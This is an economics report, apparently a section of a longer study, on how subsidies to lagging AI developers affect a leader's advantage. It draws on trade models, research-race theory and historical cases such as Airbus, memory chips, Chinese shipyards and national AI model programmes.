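Neary and Leahy conclude that a government in this position should also restrain its own firm earlier. In the example, a tax on investment that lowered the home firm's cost reduction from 3.9 to 1.6 would restore the national payoff to 19.3. Governments that support AI tend to encourage investment instead. Faster tax deductions for servers, for example, lead developers to build more, which would worsen this problem if developers also expected help later.

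Neary and Leahy find that if the home firm can commit as well as its government can, the best subsidy is zero, for the same reason that a leader's government does best to pay nothing.

### Investing early or waiting

A firm that builds first, before it knows how large the market will be, may discourage its rival but may also build too much. *Rivalry in uncertain export markets* (Dewit and Leahy, 2004) models this choice between commitment and flexibility. Each firm invests either before it learns how strong demand is or afterwards, when it can match its investment to the market. Firms choose their output only after demand is known.

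Suppose first that there are no subsidies and that a cost reduction of k again costs 2.5k². In one version, a minus c is certain to be 12. In the other, it is equally likely to be 4 or 20.

| | Firm's profit if demand is certain | Firm's expected profit if demand is uncertain |
|---|---|---|
| Both firms wait | 16.5 | 23.9 |
| The firm invests early and its rival waits | 16.9 | 22.9 |
| The firm waits and its rival invests early | 15.3 | 23.9 |
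| Both firms invest early | 15.8 | 23.0 |

Expected profits are higher in the second column because firms sell more when demand is strong and cut back when it is weak. Each firm does better by investing early if demand is certain, whatever its rival does, but by waiting if demand is uncertain. In each case both firms make the same choice, so neither becomes the leader.

A leader can emerge when uncertainty is moderate and the firms differ. In a longer version of the paper, *Rivalry in Uncertain Export Markets*, Dewit and Leahy (2001) find that without subsidies, a firm with a large cost advantage invests first. It earns more on each unit, so it gains more from the extra sales that early investment brings.

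A subsidy also makes the firms different, but its effect on who goes first depends on whether the government can commit to it.

If the home government cannot commit to a subsidy in advance, it sets the subsidy once demand is known. The home firm then has good reason to wait, because it can adjust its investment to both the market and the subsidy. Investing early helps the foreign firm, because its later output then responds less to the home firm's expansion, so the home government has less to gain from a large subsidy. In the example, the best subsidy is half of the home firm's output if the foreign firm has invested early and five-ninths if it has not. At moderate levels of uncertainty, the unsubsidised foreign firm therefore becomes the leader, even when the two firms have the same costs.

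If the government can commit to a subsidy before either firm invests, the order of investment reverses. The foreign firm can no longer reduce the subsidy, which also lowers its profit on each unit and makes early investment less worthwhile. With equal costs and moderate uncertainty, the home firm invests first and the foreign firm waits.

The government may even pay more than it otherwise would to keep the foreign firm waiting. Dewit and Leahy call this commitment deterrence. When uncertainty is somewhat greater, the government has a reason to cut the subsidy so that its own firm waits as well. It prefers that the firm keep its flexibility, because the subsidy already discourages the rival.

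The case most like that of a trailing AI developer's government is the one in which the foreign firm has much lower costs. In that case, the foreign firm still invests first over much of the middle range, even when the government has fixed its subsidy in advance. The government tries to make the foreign firm wait only when demand is more uncertain, because the firm then has more to gain from waiting and a smaller increase in the subsidy is enough to change its decision.

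A subsidising country sometimes does better by waiting than by committing early, because it can then pay more if demand turns out strong and less if it turns out weak. Dewit and Leahy find that this flexibility is worth more than commitment when uncertainty is very high, or when investment is so expensive that firms have little scope to over-invest.

### When research leaks to rivals

One developer's research may also help another. *Endogenous timing game with R&D decisions and output subsidies* (Chen and Lee, 2020) models two firms and one government, each of which chooses whether to act in the first, second or third period. The firms choose how much research to do, and the government sets the same subsidy per unit of output for both. A spillover rate between 0 and 1 is the share of each firm's cost reduction that its rival also gets.

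| Spillover rate | Order of moves that can result |
|---|---|
| Up to 0.05 | All three act together |
| About 0.05 to 0.10 | The government first, then both firms together |
| About 0.10 to 0.14 | The government first or last, with the firms acting together |
| About 0.14 to 0.61 | The government first with the firms together, or one firm, then the other, then the government |
| Above 0.61 | The government first with the firms together, or one firm first, then the other together with the government |

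(Around 0.10 there is a very narrow band in which more than one of these patterns overlaps.)

When one firm does lead, it does more research and produces more than the follower but earns slightly less, because the follower benefits from research it did not pay for. With a spillover rate of 0.5, the difference in profit is under 1%. The leader therefore has no first-mover advantage over its rival. The subsidy is not the cause, since both firms receive it at the same rate.

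Both firms in this model belong to the same country, so it cannot show what happens when a rival government helps only the follower. It is more useful for showing that the timing of policy can vary. Once spillovers are moderate, a government may act either before or after the firms under the same conditions, so a model that assumes one order may leave out the other. A low spillover rate would be a poor assumption for AI, because Chinese developers learn a good deal from American models.

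### A follower that enters sooner

A leader that is alone in a market earns extra profit only until a second firm enters. Suppose entering costs 100, the interest rate is 12%, and a second firm could earn 8 a year now, rising by 10% annually. Each year of delay saves the follower 12 in interest, so it waits until it could earn 12 a year, which takes about four years and three months. A subsidy covering a quarter of the entry cost lowers the required profit to 9 a year. The follower then enters after about 15 months, so the leader has the market to itself for about three fewer years.

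Uncertainty makes the follower wait longer than this, because demand might fall after it has paid. Economists call the value of being able to wait a real option. *Strategic investment and subsidies within an asymmetric duopoly under uncertainty* (Barbosa, Rodrigues and Sardinha, 2023) applies this approach to two firms, only one of which gets a subsidy. The subsidised firm has a newer technology that costs twice as much to install per unit of capacity but halves the cost of production. Each firm invests when demand reaches a certain level, called its trigger.

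If the unsubsidised firm is already in the market, any subsidy lowers the threshold at which the other firm invests and shortens the leader's time alone in the market. This is true whether the subsidy covers part of the investment or pays for each unit sold. The leader cannot respond by investing earlier, since it has already invested.

If neither firm has invested, the leader can react to its rival's subsidy. As the subsidy rises from zero, both firms become willing to invest at lower demand, so the leader also moves sooner. Once the subsidy reaches about a fifth of the subsidised firm's cost, that firm invests first instead. A larger subsidy can then delay investment, because the other firm now prefers to follow and the subsidised firm, less worried about being beaten, can wait for higher demand. Barbosa and colleagues therefore advise governments against subsidies in the range where this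 happens.

### What this means for a data centre

Suppose a leading developer plans a $10 billion data centre, in line with the server purchase in the earlier tax relief example. All the figures are assumptions. The building and its power connection cost $4 billion and have no other use. The chips cost $6 billion, and the developer could resell them for $3 billion soon after installation. Over the life of the chips, the centre would earn $15 billion after running costs if no new rival entered, but only $7 billion if a subsidised rival did.

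| Stage when the developer learns of the subsidy | Already sunk | Earnings needed to carry on | Decision if it expects to earn $7 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planning | $0 | $10 billion | Cancel |
| Building finished, chips not yet bought | $4 billion | $6 billion | Continue |
| Chips installed | $7 billion | $3 billion | Continue |
| Chips worn out and due for replacement | $10 billion | $6 billion | Replace them |

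The same subsidy stops the project at the planning stage but not later. If the developer has already built the centre, it keeps operating, though it ends up with a loss of $3 billion instead of a profit of $5 billion. At that point, a rival government can use the subsidy to make leading less profitable, but not to push the developer out of the market.

How firmly a data centre commits its owner depends on what else the owner could do with it. Chips are less of a commitment when they are scarce, because other companies will pay well for them. If the developer in the example could resell its chips for the full $6 billion, it would keep them only if it expected to earn more than that by using them. Renting computing power by the month hardly commits a developer at all, but a long contract can commit it as firmly as ownership if it must pay even for capacity it doesn't use.

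The cost of training a model is almost entirely sunk. Once the model exists, its developer gains by selling access at any price above the cost of running it. A subsidised rival is therefore more likely to force down the price of a leading model than to drive it off the market. This protects the developer's place in the current generation, but the developer may be less willing to pay for the next one because it now expects lower prices.

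On the follower's side, money a state fund has already handed over, as in DeepSeek's completed funding round, is a commitment because the fund cannot easily take it back. A multi-year target for a national fund is not a commitment, because the government can still change the amount, timing and recipients.

The details of the announcement also matter for projects that leading developers have not yet started. If China fixed the amount and conditions of its support before American developers ordered their next chips, they might order fewer. Dewit and Leahy's model suggests that American developers would have a reason to build sooner if China promised support but left the amount open.

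## Does a subsidy close the gap in a long research race?

In most models of long research races, a subsidy to the laggard narrows the gap without closing it. If the laggard catches up by copying, the gap widens again once a temporary subsidy ends, while a permanent subsidy keeps it smaller. If being ahead makes further progress easier, even a short subsidy can decide who ends up in front, provided it comes before the gap is too wide.

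### Why a lead can grow

In the two-firm model, equal firms that choose output at the same time earn 16 each. If one firm's unit cost falls by 1 and the other's rises by 1, they earn 25 and 9. If the follower then caught up, it would gain 7 and the leader would lose 9, so the leader is willing to spend more to stay ahead than the follower is to catch up. A government could reverse this by promising the follower more than 2 for catching up.

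The firms' combined profit is also higher with the gap (34) than without it (32). In *A Model of the Evolution of Duopoly*, Budd, Harris and Vickers (1993) found that the gap between two competing firms tends to move in whichever direction raises their combined payoff. That payoff includes the cost of their efforts, so the gap does not always widen. The laggard can work harder than the leader when everything else favours the leader, because the firms' efforts and the movement of the gap can reinforce each other.

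Luck strongly affects what the follower does. In *Perfect Equilibrium in a Model of a Race*, Harris and Vickers (1985) found that when two players race to a finishing line for a single prize, the winner often behaves exactly as if it had no rival. Which player wins depends on how much each values the prize, how patient it is and how efficiently it makes progress. A subsidy could change any of these except perhaps patience, but a subsidy too small to change which player is the favourite would probably achieve little. *Preemption, Leapfrogging and Competition in Patent Races* similarly concludes that a follower drops out unless it has some hope of jumping ahead, even if its chance of winning is almost as good as the leader's.

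When progress is uncertain, the follower has more reason to continue. In the main model of *Racing with Uncertainty* (Harris and Vickers, 1987), the leader still works harder than the follower, and efforts rise as the gap narrows. *Dynamic R&D Competition* (Grossman and Shapiro, 1987) reports the same result for a two-stage race. A subsidy that brings the follower closer therefore also gives the leader a reason to speed up.

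*Increasing Dominance With No Efficiency Effect* (Cabral, 2000) shows how a lead can grow even if both firms have the same research budget. In its model, each firm chooses only which of two research paths to follow. Firms on the same path succeed or fail together, so a laggard that copies the leader's choice cannot catch up. The laggard therefore tends to choose the other path, even if it is slightly less promising, and on average falls further behind. This result holds when the leader is well ahead and the paths are almost equally good. If one path is much better, both firms take it. In this model, a subsidy that only matched the leader's budget would not stop the gap from growing.

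### Temporary and permanent subsidies

Copying works in the opposite direction. Suppose that every quarter the leader's own research adds 1.5 months to its lead, while the laggard closes a quarter of the existing gap by copying. Next quarter's gap is then

0.75 × this quarter's gap + 1.5.

The gap settles at 6 months, where copying narrows it as fast as the leader widens it. Suppose a subsidy lets the laggard close another half month each quarter through its own research.

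| Quarters since the subsidy began | Gap with a one-year subsidy (months) | Gap with a permanent subsidy (months) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 6 | 6 |
| 1 | 5.5 | 5.5 |
| 4 | 4.6 | 4.6 |
| 6 | 5.2 | 4.4 |
| 8 | 5.6 | 4.2 |
| 12 | 5.9 | 4.1 |
| Long run | 6 | 4 |

Half of the temporary subsidy's effect is gone about seven months after the subsidy ends. The laggard copies a share of the gap, so a smaller gap leaves it less to copy. For the same reason, the gap under the permanent subsidy stops shrinking at 4 months. Closing it completely would take a subsidy that is three times as large and matches everything the leader adds.

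Faster copying can narrow the gap as much as the permanent subsidy does. If the laggard closed 37.5% of the gap each quarter instead of 25%, the gap would also settle at 4 months without the subsidy. The leader can slow copying, for example by making its models harder to distil. If this reduced the share of the gap that the laggard closes each quarter from 25% to 20%, the gap with the permanent subsidy would settle at 5 months, and the leader would regain half of the lead it lost to the subsidy.

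### A country that subsidised its own lead

In 1981, the United States introduced a tax credit for research to protect its shrinking lead. The credit raised the effective American subsidy from about 5% of research costs to about 19%, while the average in rival countries stayed near 4%. *Innovation and Trade Policy in a Globalized World* (Akcigit, Ates and Impullitti, 2021) estimates the credit's effect with a model of the United States and six competitors, including Japan and Germany.

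In the model, one American and one foreign firm in each product line try to improve their product's quality step by step. A firm that is behind can jump several steps with one success, while a firm far ahead has less room to extend its lead. After calibration, when the firm that is furthest behind succeeds, it advances more than one step 67% of the time. This "advantage of backwardness" helps the model reproduce how quickly other countries caught up in the late 1970s.

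The tax credit only slightly slowed the loss of the American lead. A much larger subsidy of 54%, the best rate for the 35 years to 2016, would have preserved far more of it. Akcigit and colleagues estimate the gain from the actual credit at 0.38% of consumption a year over that period, compared with 1.17% for the larger subsidy.

These gains are slow to arrive. For roughly the first 17 years, the credit left Americans worse off, because it moved resources from consumption to research and pushed up wages, which made American firms less competitive. A government that expects the AI race to be over within a few years might never see a net benefit from such a subsidy. In the model, the best subsidy is smaller when the government has a shorter planning horizon.

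In the one-round model, the leader's government did best by paying no subsidy. Akcigit and colleagues reach a different answer mainly because each invention makes later ones easier, and firms ignore that benefit when they decide how much research to do. Their main estimates of the best subsidy also assume that foreign governments do not respond with subsidies of their own.

### Cheap finance for everyone

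A subsidy open to all firms on equal terms can still favour the leader. Liu, Mian and Sufi (2022) show in *Low Interest Rates, Market Power, and Productivity Growth* that when the interest rate falls for two competing firms, the leader's investment rises more than the follower's.

In the simplest example, the gap between two firms can be zero, one or two steps. Level firms earn 0.5 each per period. If one is ahead, it earns 1 and the other earns nothing. A two-step lead is permanent. A firm that invests at rate η pays η²/2 per period and advances, on average, once every 1/η periods.

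A leader that is one step ahead gains no extra income from a second step, but that step makes its lead permanent. A permanent lead is worth 1/r, where r is the interest rate, so it is very valuable when interest rates are low. To gain a permanent lead, the follower must first catch up and then win an expensive contest against an equal rival, which discourages it from investing.

The table shows the solution at four interest rates, each the same for both firms. If a period lasts five years, the rates are equivalent to 20%, 10%, 4% and 2% a year.

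| Interest rate per period | Leader's investment rate | Follower's investment rate | Chance that the follower draws level before the lead becomes permanent |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0.15 | 0.37 | 72% |
| 50% | 0.54 | 0.56 | 51% |
| 20% | 1.80 | 1.06 | 37% |
| 10% | 3.75 | 1.96 | 34% |

Both firms invest more as finance gets cheaper, but the follower's chances get worse. Public loan guarantees for every AI developer might have a similar effect, even on identical terms. The comparison is loose because the model's interest rate also determines how much firms value distant profits, while a guarantee on data-centre debt would change only the cost of borrowing.

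Targeted support does better in this example. Suppose the interest rate is 20% per period and governments pay half the investment costs of whichever firm is behind. The follower's investment rate rises from 1.06 to 1.85. The leader responds by raising its own from 1.80 to 2.19, and the follower's chance of drawing level rises from 37% to 46%. If the leader had not responded, the chance would have been 51%.

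In the full model, the leader can pull many steps ahead, and a follower that is too far behind stops investing. Liu and colleagues tested cutting followers' investment costs by 10% and making the leader's technology spread to them 10% faster. When interest rates were low, the cost cut did little for productivity growth, but faster spreading still raised it because it reaches even followers that have stopped investing. If faster spreading reaches only followers close behind the leader, its effect fades as interest rates approach zero, because most followers are too far back to benefit.

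These results depend on followers having to catch up gradually. If a follower can always leap past the leader in one step, cheaper finance raises investment and growth. Liu and colleagues find that the result from the simple example still holds if such leaps happen only sometimes.

### Learning by doing

A temporary subsidy can have a lasting effect if firms learn by producing. Suppose each unit a firm sells in one round lowers its unit cost in the next by 0.25. In the first round, firm 1 leads and the follower may get a subsidy. In the second, the firms choose their outputs at the same time, without a subsidy. For simplicity, assume the firms ignore the value of learning when they choose their first-round output.

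| First-round subsidy per unit to follower | First-round outputs, leader and follower | Later cost reductions, leader and follower | Second-round outputs, leader and follower |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 6 and 3 | 1.5 and 0.75 | 4.75 and 4 |
| 2 | 5 and 4.5 | 1.25 and 1.13 | 4.46 and 4.33 |
| 4 | 4 and 6 | 1 and 1.5 | 4.17 and 4.67 |

Without a subsidy, the leader keeps part of its lead in the second round even though it no longer moves first. A subsidy of 4 per unit puts the follower ahead, even after the subsidy ends. Cabral mentions earlier work with Michael Riordan that sets out conditions under which learning by doing makes a lead grow over time. Under those conditions, the effect of an early subsidy could also grow.

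The effect is weaker if firms learn from each other. If half of what each firm learns also reaches its rival, the second-round gap halves, whichever firm is ahead. An AI developer probably learns how to run its models more cheaply as it serves more customers, but its rivals can learn some of the same techniques from published research.

### When the leader changes its fees and openness

Customers learn too. A company that builds a product on one developer's AI model learns how to test the model, instruct it and work around its weaknesses. Some of this knowledge is useless with another developer's model, which gives the company a reason not to switch.

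*The Economics of AI Foundation Models* (Xu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) models how an established developer keeps a customer. In the first period, the developer chooses a high or low fee and decides how open to make its model, for example by publishing its weights, documentation and tools. Openness makes the model easier to adapt, so the customer uses it more. But some of what the developer publishes also makes it easier to adapt a rival's model, which arrives in the second period at a low fee.

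A customer stays with the first model if what it has learned about that model saves it at least as much as the published material would save it on the rival's model. The developer chooses one of three strategies, depending on how much customers learn through use.

| Strategy | When it pays | First-period fee | Openness | Second period |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harvest | Customers learn little | High | Full | Customer switches to the rival |
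| Defend | Customers learn a moderate amount | High | Restricted | Customer stays |
| Dominate | Customers learn a lot | Low | Partial, but more open than Defend | Customer stays |

Suppose a government pays part of the customer's bill for each unit of use, whichever model the customer chooses. The developer still receives its full fee. Extra use makes a high fee more profitable, so the subsidy can move the developer from Dominate to Defend, or from Defend to Harvest.

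The amounts below come from applying the model's formulas to the values in Xu and colleagues' illustrations. The customer earns 5 per unit of use, the fees are 2.5 and 0.8, and the subsidy is 0.5. The learning rate measures how much easier each unit of use makes it to adapt the same developer's model later.

| Learning rate | Strategy without and with the subsidy | Public spending | Change in established developer's profit | Change in rival's profit | Change in customer's profit | Change in benefit to users |
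|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.06 | Defend, then Harvest | 9.2 | +1.5 | +11.8 | +26.5 | +97.9 |
| 0.12 | Defend in both cases | 4.5 | +1.7 | 0 | +4.8 | +7.2 |
| 0.185 | Dominate, then Defend | 5.1 | +2.1 | 0 | −3.0 | −7.5 |

In the bottom row, the developer raises its first-period fee by 1.7, more than three times the subsidy, and makes its model less open. The customer pays more even after the subsidy and uses the model less. The developer's profit rises by about 40% of what the government spends, and everyone else in the market is worse off or no better off.

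That outcome is unusual in this example. It occurs only at learning rates between about 0.180 and 0.187, in a model that covers rates up to about 0.255. At the other rates, the customer gains from the subsidy. Xu and colleagues also stress that they do not claim the established developer captures all the public money.

In the top row, the developer loses its customer to the rival but earns more than before. The subsidy makes the customer use the model so much in the first period that the developer prefers to charge a high fee then and give up the later business.

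Few governments subsidise the use of AI models directly, and most of the programmes described earlier pay for computing. The model also assumes that competing AI models are almost equally capable, so it is more relevant to routine work than to tasks that only the best AI model can do. Customers are also harder to keep if they can apply most of what they learned using one AI model to another. Polsia, for instance, moved most of its work to MiniMax.

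Developers do change how open their models are. Xu and colleagues point to Meta, which let anyone download its Llama models through 2025 but released Muse Spark in 2026 without downloadable weights. OpenAI moved partly in the other direction by adding open-weight models to its range in 2025. Neither change shows that the developer was following one of the three strategies, since developers have many other reasons to open or close a model.

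### Which assumptions fit AI?

AI models increasingly help with research on their successors, which favours the leader. Gan illustrates how strong this effect could be with a scale from 0, where AI automates machine-learning engineering, to 1, where it surpasses human scientists in every field. With the same compute, research goes ten times as fast at 1 as at 0. In the main scenario, a developer takes 18 months to climb the scale and covers the second half in the last three months.

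On such a path, a lead that stays constant in months widens in capability. Suppose a follower takes the same path four months later. When it starts, the leader is 0.06 ahead. When the leader reaches 1, the follower is at 0.41, so the gap is about ten times as wide. These numbers are assumed rather than measured, but any path that accelerates this sharply has a similar effect.

The lead in months could grow as well. In the copying example, suppose that better models now let the leader add 35% of the existing gap each quarter. The laggard still closes 25% by copying and, by working harder, another 0.6 months. Next quarter's gap is then

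1.1 × this quarter's gap − 0.6.

A gap of exactly 6 months stays the same, a larger one grows and a smaller one shrinks. A gap that starts at 7 months reaches almost 16 months after six years. If a subsidy closes an extra half a month per quarter for just the first year, that gap falls to 5.1 months, then keeps shrinking without further help and has almost disappeared after six years. The same one-year subsidy had no lasting effect when copying was the stronger force.

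The evidence so far fits the copying example better. Chinese developers have stayed within months of American ones despite having much less compute, and there is no clear sign that the gap is growing without limit. That could change if American developers kept their best models for internal research, because rivals would have less to copy while the leaders could still use those models to speed up their own work. Conversely, Gan argues that if every developer published its findings immediately, none could get ahead.

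The requirement that followers catch up gradually fits some AI rivalries better than others. Anthropic and OpenAI have overtaken each other within months, so neither can count on discouraging the other. Chinese developers have mostly followed American ones at a distance, which is closer to the race Liu and colleagues describe.

Compute subsidies would also have to be much larger later in the race. In Gan's scenario, a developer must quadruple its research compute to double its pace. A follower that is 0.1 behind on the capability scale needs about 60% more research compute than the leader to advance at the same speed. A follower that is 0.5 behind needs ten times the leader's research compute, which it cannot get with money alone while advanced chips are scarce.

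## What have subsidies done to front-runners in other industries and in AI?

Subsidies have taken a great deal of profit and business from front-runners in some industries, but the countries that paid for them rarely made their money back. European support for Airbus cost Boeing most of what it could have earned from one of its planes, and subsidised Chinese shipyards overtook those of Japan and South Korea. European computer makers received public money for decades but never caught IBM. In AI, state support has helped Chinese firms grow, but by late 2026 no government programme outside the United States and China had produced a frontier model.

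Most estimates of these effects depend on comparing an industry with the same industry without the subsidy, which nobody can observe. Researchers usually build a model of the industry, adjust it until it reproduces actual prices and sales, and then remove the subsidy from the model.

### Wide-bodied aircraft

In 1967 the French, British and German governments agreed to pay the whole cost of developing a European airliner, according to Works in Progress' *How Airbus took off*. The project became Airbus in 1970. Its first plane, the A300, was a wide-body for medium-range routes, a part of the market that had just opened up. Airbus delivered the first A300 in 1974 but sold few until 1979. Although Boeing led the industry, Airbus was first with this type of plane, and Boeing's closest equivalent, the 767, followed in 1982.

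*Industrial Policy and International Competition in Wide-Bodied Jet Aircraft* (Baldwin and Krugman, 1988) estimates what would have happened without Airbus. In the model, Airbus and Boeing sell identical planes, compete by choosing how many to build (Cournot competition), and build more cheaply as they gain experience. Airbus had to repay its government loans only if it made a profit, so Baldwin and Krugman treated the governments as shareholders who would accept a low return.

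| | With Airbus | Without Airbus |
|---|---|---|
| Boeing's profit on the 767 | $1.0 billion | $6.3 billion |
| Number of 767s sold | 573 | 542 |
| Price of a plane in 1984 | $50 million | $69 million |
| Cost of the subsidy to Europe | $1.5 billion | 0 |

(The profits and the subsidy are values in 1974, at a discount rate of 5% a year.)

In the model, Boeing loses 84% of its profit but sells slightly more planes than it would have without Airbus as a competitor, because lower prices attract more buyers. Boeing also stays ahead, as Airbus's share of sales falls from 47% in 1982 to 33% in the 1990s, partly because Airbus's costs are 17% higher than Boeing's for production runs of the same length.

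Europe's national payoff drops by the full $1.5 billion, but European buyers gain $1.4 billion from getting planes sooner and at lower prices, so Europe as a whole roughly breaks even. The United States loses about $3 billion because Boeing loses $5.3 billion and American buyers gain only $2.3 billion. Other countries gain $1.8 billion without paying anything. Boeing entered the market despite the subsidy, whereas in Krugman's entry example a subsidy promised early enough kept it out.

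The result for Europe depends heavily on how sensitive airlines are to price, which Baldwin and Krugman had to guess. If airlines are less sensitive, the subsidy costs $0.3 billion and European buyers gain almost $2 billion. If they are more sensitive, it costs about $2 billion and buyers gain about $1 billion. The United States loses in every version Baldwin and Krugman tried.

Two economists criticised the study in comments published with it. Richard Harris objected that Baldwin and Krugman had inferred the subsidy from their model instead of measuring it, and had ignored the help Boeing got from military contracts. Catherine Mann pointed out that without Airbus, McDonnell Douglas might have built a similar plane, in which case Boeing would never have earned the full $6.3 billion. She also noted that aircraft makers carry experience from one generation of planes to the next. A study of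 one plane therefore misses part of what Europe got for its subsidy. Airbus delivered more airliners than Boeing in every year from 2019 to 2025, partly because of Boeing's safety problems.

A 1992 agreement between the United States and Europe reduced subsidies by limiting direct government support to a third of a new plane's development cost. *Airbus versus Boeing Revisited* (Irwin and Pavcnik, 2001) compared prices before and after the agreement, allowing for economic growth, oil prices, market concentration and the general trend. Prices rose by about 3.7%, which is what the paper's model predicts if the cost of building each plane rises by about 5%. Boeing's prices rose about as much as Airbus's, as one would expect if the subsidies had been forcing Boeing to charge less. The evidence isn't conclusive, because the agreement covered both makers and there was no unaffected group for comparison.

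Irwin and Pavcnik also simulated the arrival of the A380, a very large plane Airbus was developing to compete with Boeing's 747. Governments were expected to cover about a third of its estimated $12 billion development cost. In the simulation, the 747 lost up to 14.8 percentage points of the long-range wide-body market, but Airbus's existing wide-bodies lost even more. Airbus said it needed to sell 250 A380s to break even. It had delivered 251 when production ended in 2021, but development had cost far more than planned.

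The World Trade Organization (WTO) later ruled against both sides. It found that Airbus could not have launched its planes when it did without government loans, and in 2019 it allowed the United States to put tariffs on $7.5 billion of European goods a year. In 2020 it allowed the European Union to do the same to $4 billion of American goods because of support for Boeing. The two sides suspended these tariffs in 2021. The rulings confirm that subsidies took sales from a rival, but they came decades after the A300, and the WTO did not assess whether the subsidies were worth their cost to the countries that gave them.

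### Memory chips

American companies also lost their lead in memory chips. According to the Cato Institute, US firms that made chips for sale to others held the entire American market for DRAM, the main type of computer memory, in 1975, but only 5% by 1986. Japanese firms had taken most of the rest, with help from joint research programmes and a home market that was hard for foreigners to enter.

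The two economists who studied the A300 also simulated the 16K generation of memory chips, which sold mainly between 1978 and 1983. They estimated that Japan's informal barriers worked like a 26% tariff. In their model, no Japanese firm would have entered the market without the barriers, because Japanese firms needed the protected home sales to gain experience and cut their costs. But Japanese buyers would have paid $1.37 a chip instead of $1.47. Protection therefore created a Japanese industry in the model but left Japan about 5% worse off in this market. That loss is partly due to the model's assumption that firms made no profit, which meant Japan had no profit to gain.

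In *Learning-by-Doing Spillovers in the Semiconductor Industry*, Irwin and Klenow (1994) measured how firms learned, using quarterly firm-level data on seven generations of DRAM from 1974 to 1992. A firm's unit cost fell by about 20% each time its experience doubled. It learned about a third as much from a chip made by another firm, domestic or foreign, as from one of its own.

Suppose a leader has made four million chips and a follower one million. If firms learned only from their own production, the leader would be two doublings ahead and its costs would be 36% lower. If each firm also learns a third as much from the other's output as from its own, the leader has the equivalent of 4.33 million chips' experience and the follower 2.33 million, so the leader's costs are only about 18% lower. When a government subsidises its own firm's output, about a third of the learning reaches foreign rivals.

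Irwin and Klenow found that experience with one generation of chips clearly helped with the next in only two of seven cases. When the industry moved from 16K to 64K chips, seven firms entered and five left. A lead gained through subsidised production might therefore last only one product cycle, or three to five years. Japanese firms stayed ahead for longer than that, so they probably had other advantages, such as cheap finance for new factories. Samsung of South Korea overtook them in the early 1990s, helped by a 1986 trade agreement that pushed Japan to restrict its output. For two generations of chips, the agreement had about the same effect as raising Japanese producers' costs by 25%.

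The United States also subsidised its own firms through a research consortium called Sematech. *Sematech* (Irwin and Klenow, 1996) found that members then spent less on research overall, probably because they shared work each would otherwise have done alone. The subsidy may have saved them money without speeding up research much.

Newer estimates by Goldberg, Juhász and their colleagues also show that much chipmaking knowledge crosses borders. They add that this happens because companies choose to share it with customers and suppliers, and can also refuse. A follower that relies on learning from the leader could therefore lose that help when it needs it most.

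### Ships

In 2006 China's government named shipbuilding a strategic industry. Most of its support was hidden in cheap land, loans and materials. *Detection and Impact of Industrial Subsidies* (Kalouptsidi, 2018) estimated that support by inferring shipyards' costs from their prices and production before and after 2006. Chinese yards' costs fell by 13% to 20% more than other factors could explain, equivalent to $1.5 billion to $4.5 billion in subsidies up to 2012. Ship buyers gained little from the subsidies, but without them China's market share would have been less than half as large and Japan's 70% larger.

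In *China's Industrial Policy*, Barwick, Kalouptsidi and Zahur (2019) covered more kinds of support, including help for new shipyards, and estimated a much larger total, more than 500 billion yuan (over $70 billion) between 2006 and 2013. They modelled each yard's decisions to open, expand, produce and close, and found that only 64 yards would have opened without the subsidies, instead of 143. China's share of the world market rose by more than 40%, and about 70% of the extra production came at the expense of other countries.

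One study estimates that Chinese shipbuilders' profits rose by only about 18 fen for each yuan of subsidy. China therefore lost about 82 fen per yuan, even as it became the world's largest shipbuilder. That loss doesn't account for the benefits of cheaper shipping, which the study estimates raised China's trade by about 5%.

China's subsidies for opening new shipyards wasted the most money, because they attracted small, inefficient firms that later stood idle. Subsidies for production and for expanding existing yards did better, at least at winning market share. China spent most heavily during a boom, when building capacity was expensive, and would have got much more for its money in the slump that followed. From 2013 the government favoured a list of approved yards, which could have reduced the waste if the list had been made up of the most efficient ones.

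### Computer makers that never caught up

European governments tried for decades to build a rival to IBM. In 1973 the French company CII, Siemens of Germany and Philips of the Netherlands formed Unidata, a joint venture to design and sell a common range of computers. It collapsed in 1975, when France decided to merge CII with a company part-owned by the American firm Honeywell. France nationalised the successor company, Bull, in 1982 and was still covering its losses in 1994, when the European Commission approved 11.1 billion francs (about $2 billion) of aid. Government support may have kept these firms going longer, but it did not threaten IBM's lead.

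From 1982 to 1992, Japan's government spent roughly $400 million on the Fifth Generation project to build computers that could reason logically, with many processors working at once. The researchers built working machines, but the project failed because ordinary computers had meanwhile become so fast and cheap that few customers wanted a special design. In memory chips, by contrast, Japanese firms had known what product to make and competed on making it well. Subsidies probably help a follower more when the leader has already shown which approach works.

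### Chinese AI firms

The best evidence on AI subsidies comes from facial recognition. *Data-intensive Innovation and the State* (Beraja, Yang and Yuchtman, 2023) studies Chinese firms that won contracts from local police. Some contracts gave the firm access to video from many surveillance cameras, while others gave access to much less. The paper compares firms' software before and after each kind of contract to separate the effect of the data from that of the money and prestige of working for the state.

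Firms with access to more data later released substantially more commercial software, and more government software too. They could reuse what they had learned from police video in products for shops or banks. A government contract can therefore work as a subsidy even at a fair price, if it gives the supplier something valuable that rivals cannot buy. The study does not estimate whether China gained overall, or how much business these firms took from foreign rivals.

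Governments would find it harder to help language model developers by sharing data, because these developers train their models largely on public text and on data they generate or buy themselves. No government has data as important to language models as police video is to facial recognition.

In *Government as Venture Capitalists in AI* (2024), Beraja, Peng, Yang and colleagues found that Chinese government funds put about $184 billion into more than 9,600 AI firms between 2000 and 2023. Compared with private funds, government funds spread their money more widely across the country and chose firms with weaker records of producing software. Those firms later grew quickly, and private investors often followed the government's lead. Their growth could mean that officials found promising firms that private funds had missed, or that firms starting from a low base grow faster.

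Angela Zhang argues in The Wire China that the purpose of China's state investment is to coordinate a whole supply chain, and that critics who point to corruption and waste in the country's earlier chip funds misunderstand this. DeepSeek, for example, has adapted its V4 models to Huawei's chips. If the state is investing to get this kind of coordination, the money may help Chinese chipmakers more than it helps DeepSeek compete with American rivals, at least while Huawei's chips remain slower than Nvidia's.

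### National model programmes

The risk of losing access to American models gives other governments another reason to want their own. In June 2026, the United States put export controls on Anthropic's most advanced models. The company could not quickly tell foreign users from American ones, so it switched the models off for everyone, and customers in allied countries lost access without warning. General access to the more widely used model returned on 1 July.

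In *Sovereign by necessity?*, Woodward and Rogoyski (2026) conclude that no country outside the United States and China is on a credible path to its own frontier models. They cite an April 2026 index in which all 50 top-ranked models came from those two countries.

South Korea ran the most demanding programme. It set its five teams a target of 95% of the performance of leading foreign models and dropped two teams in January 2026. One of the two, the internet company Naver, had used a component from Alibaba's Qwen, although the teams were supposed to build their models from scratch. LG's model, the best known of those remaining, scored 32 on Artificial Analysis' index that month, when the best American model scored about 50.

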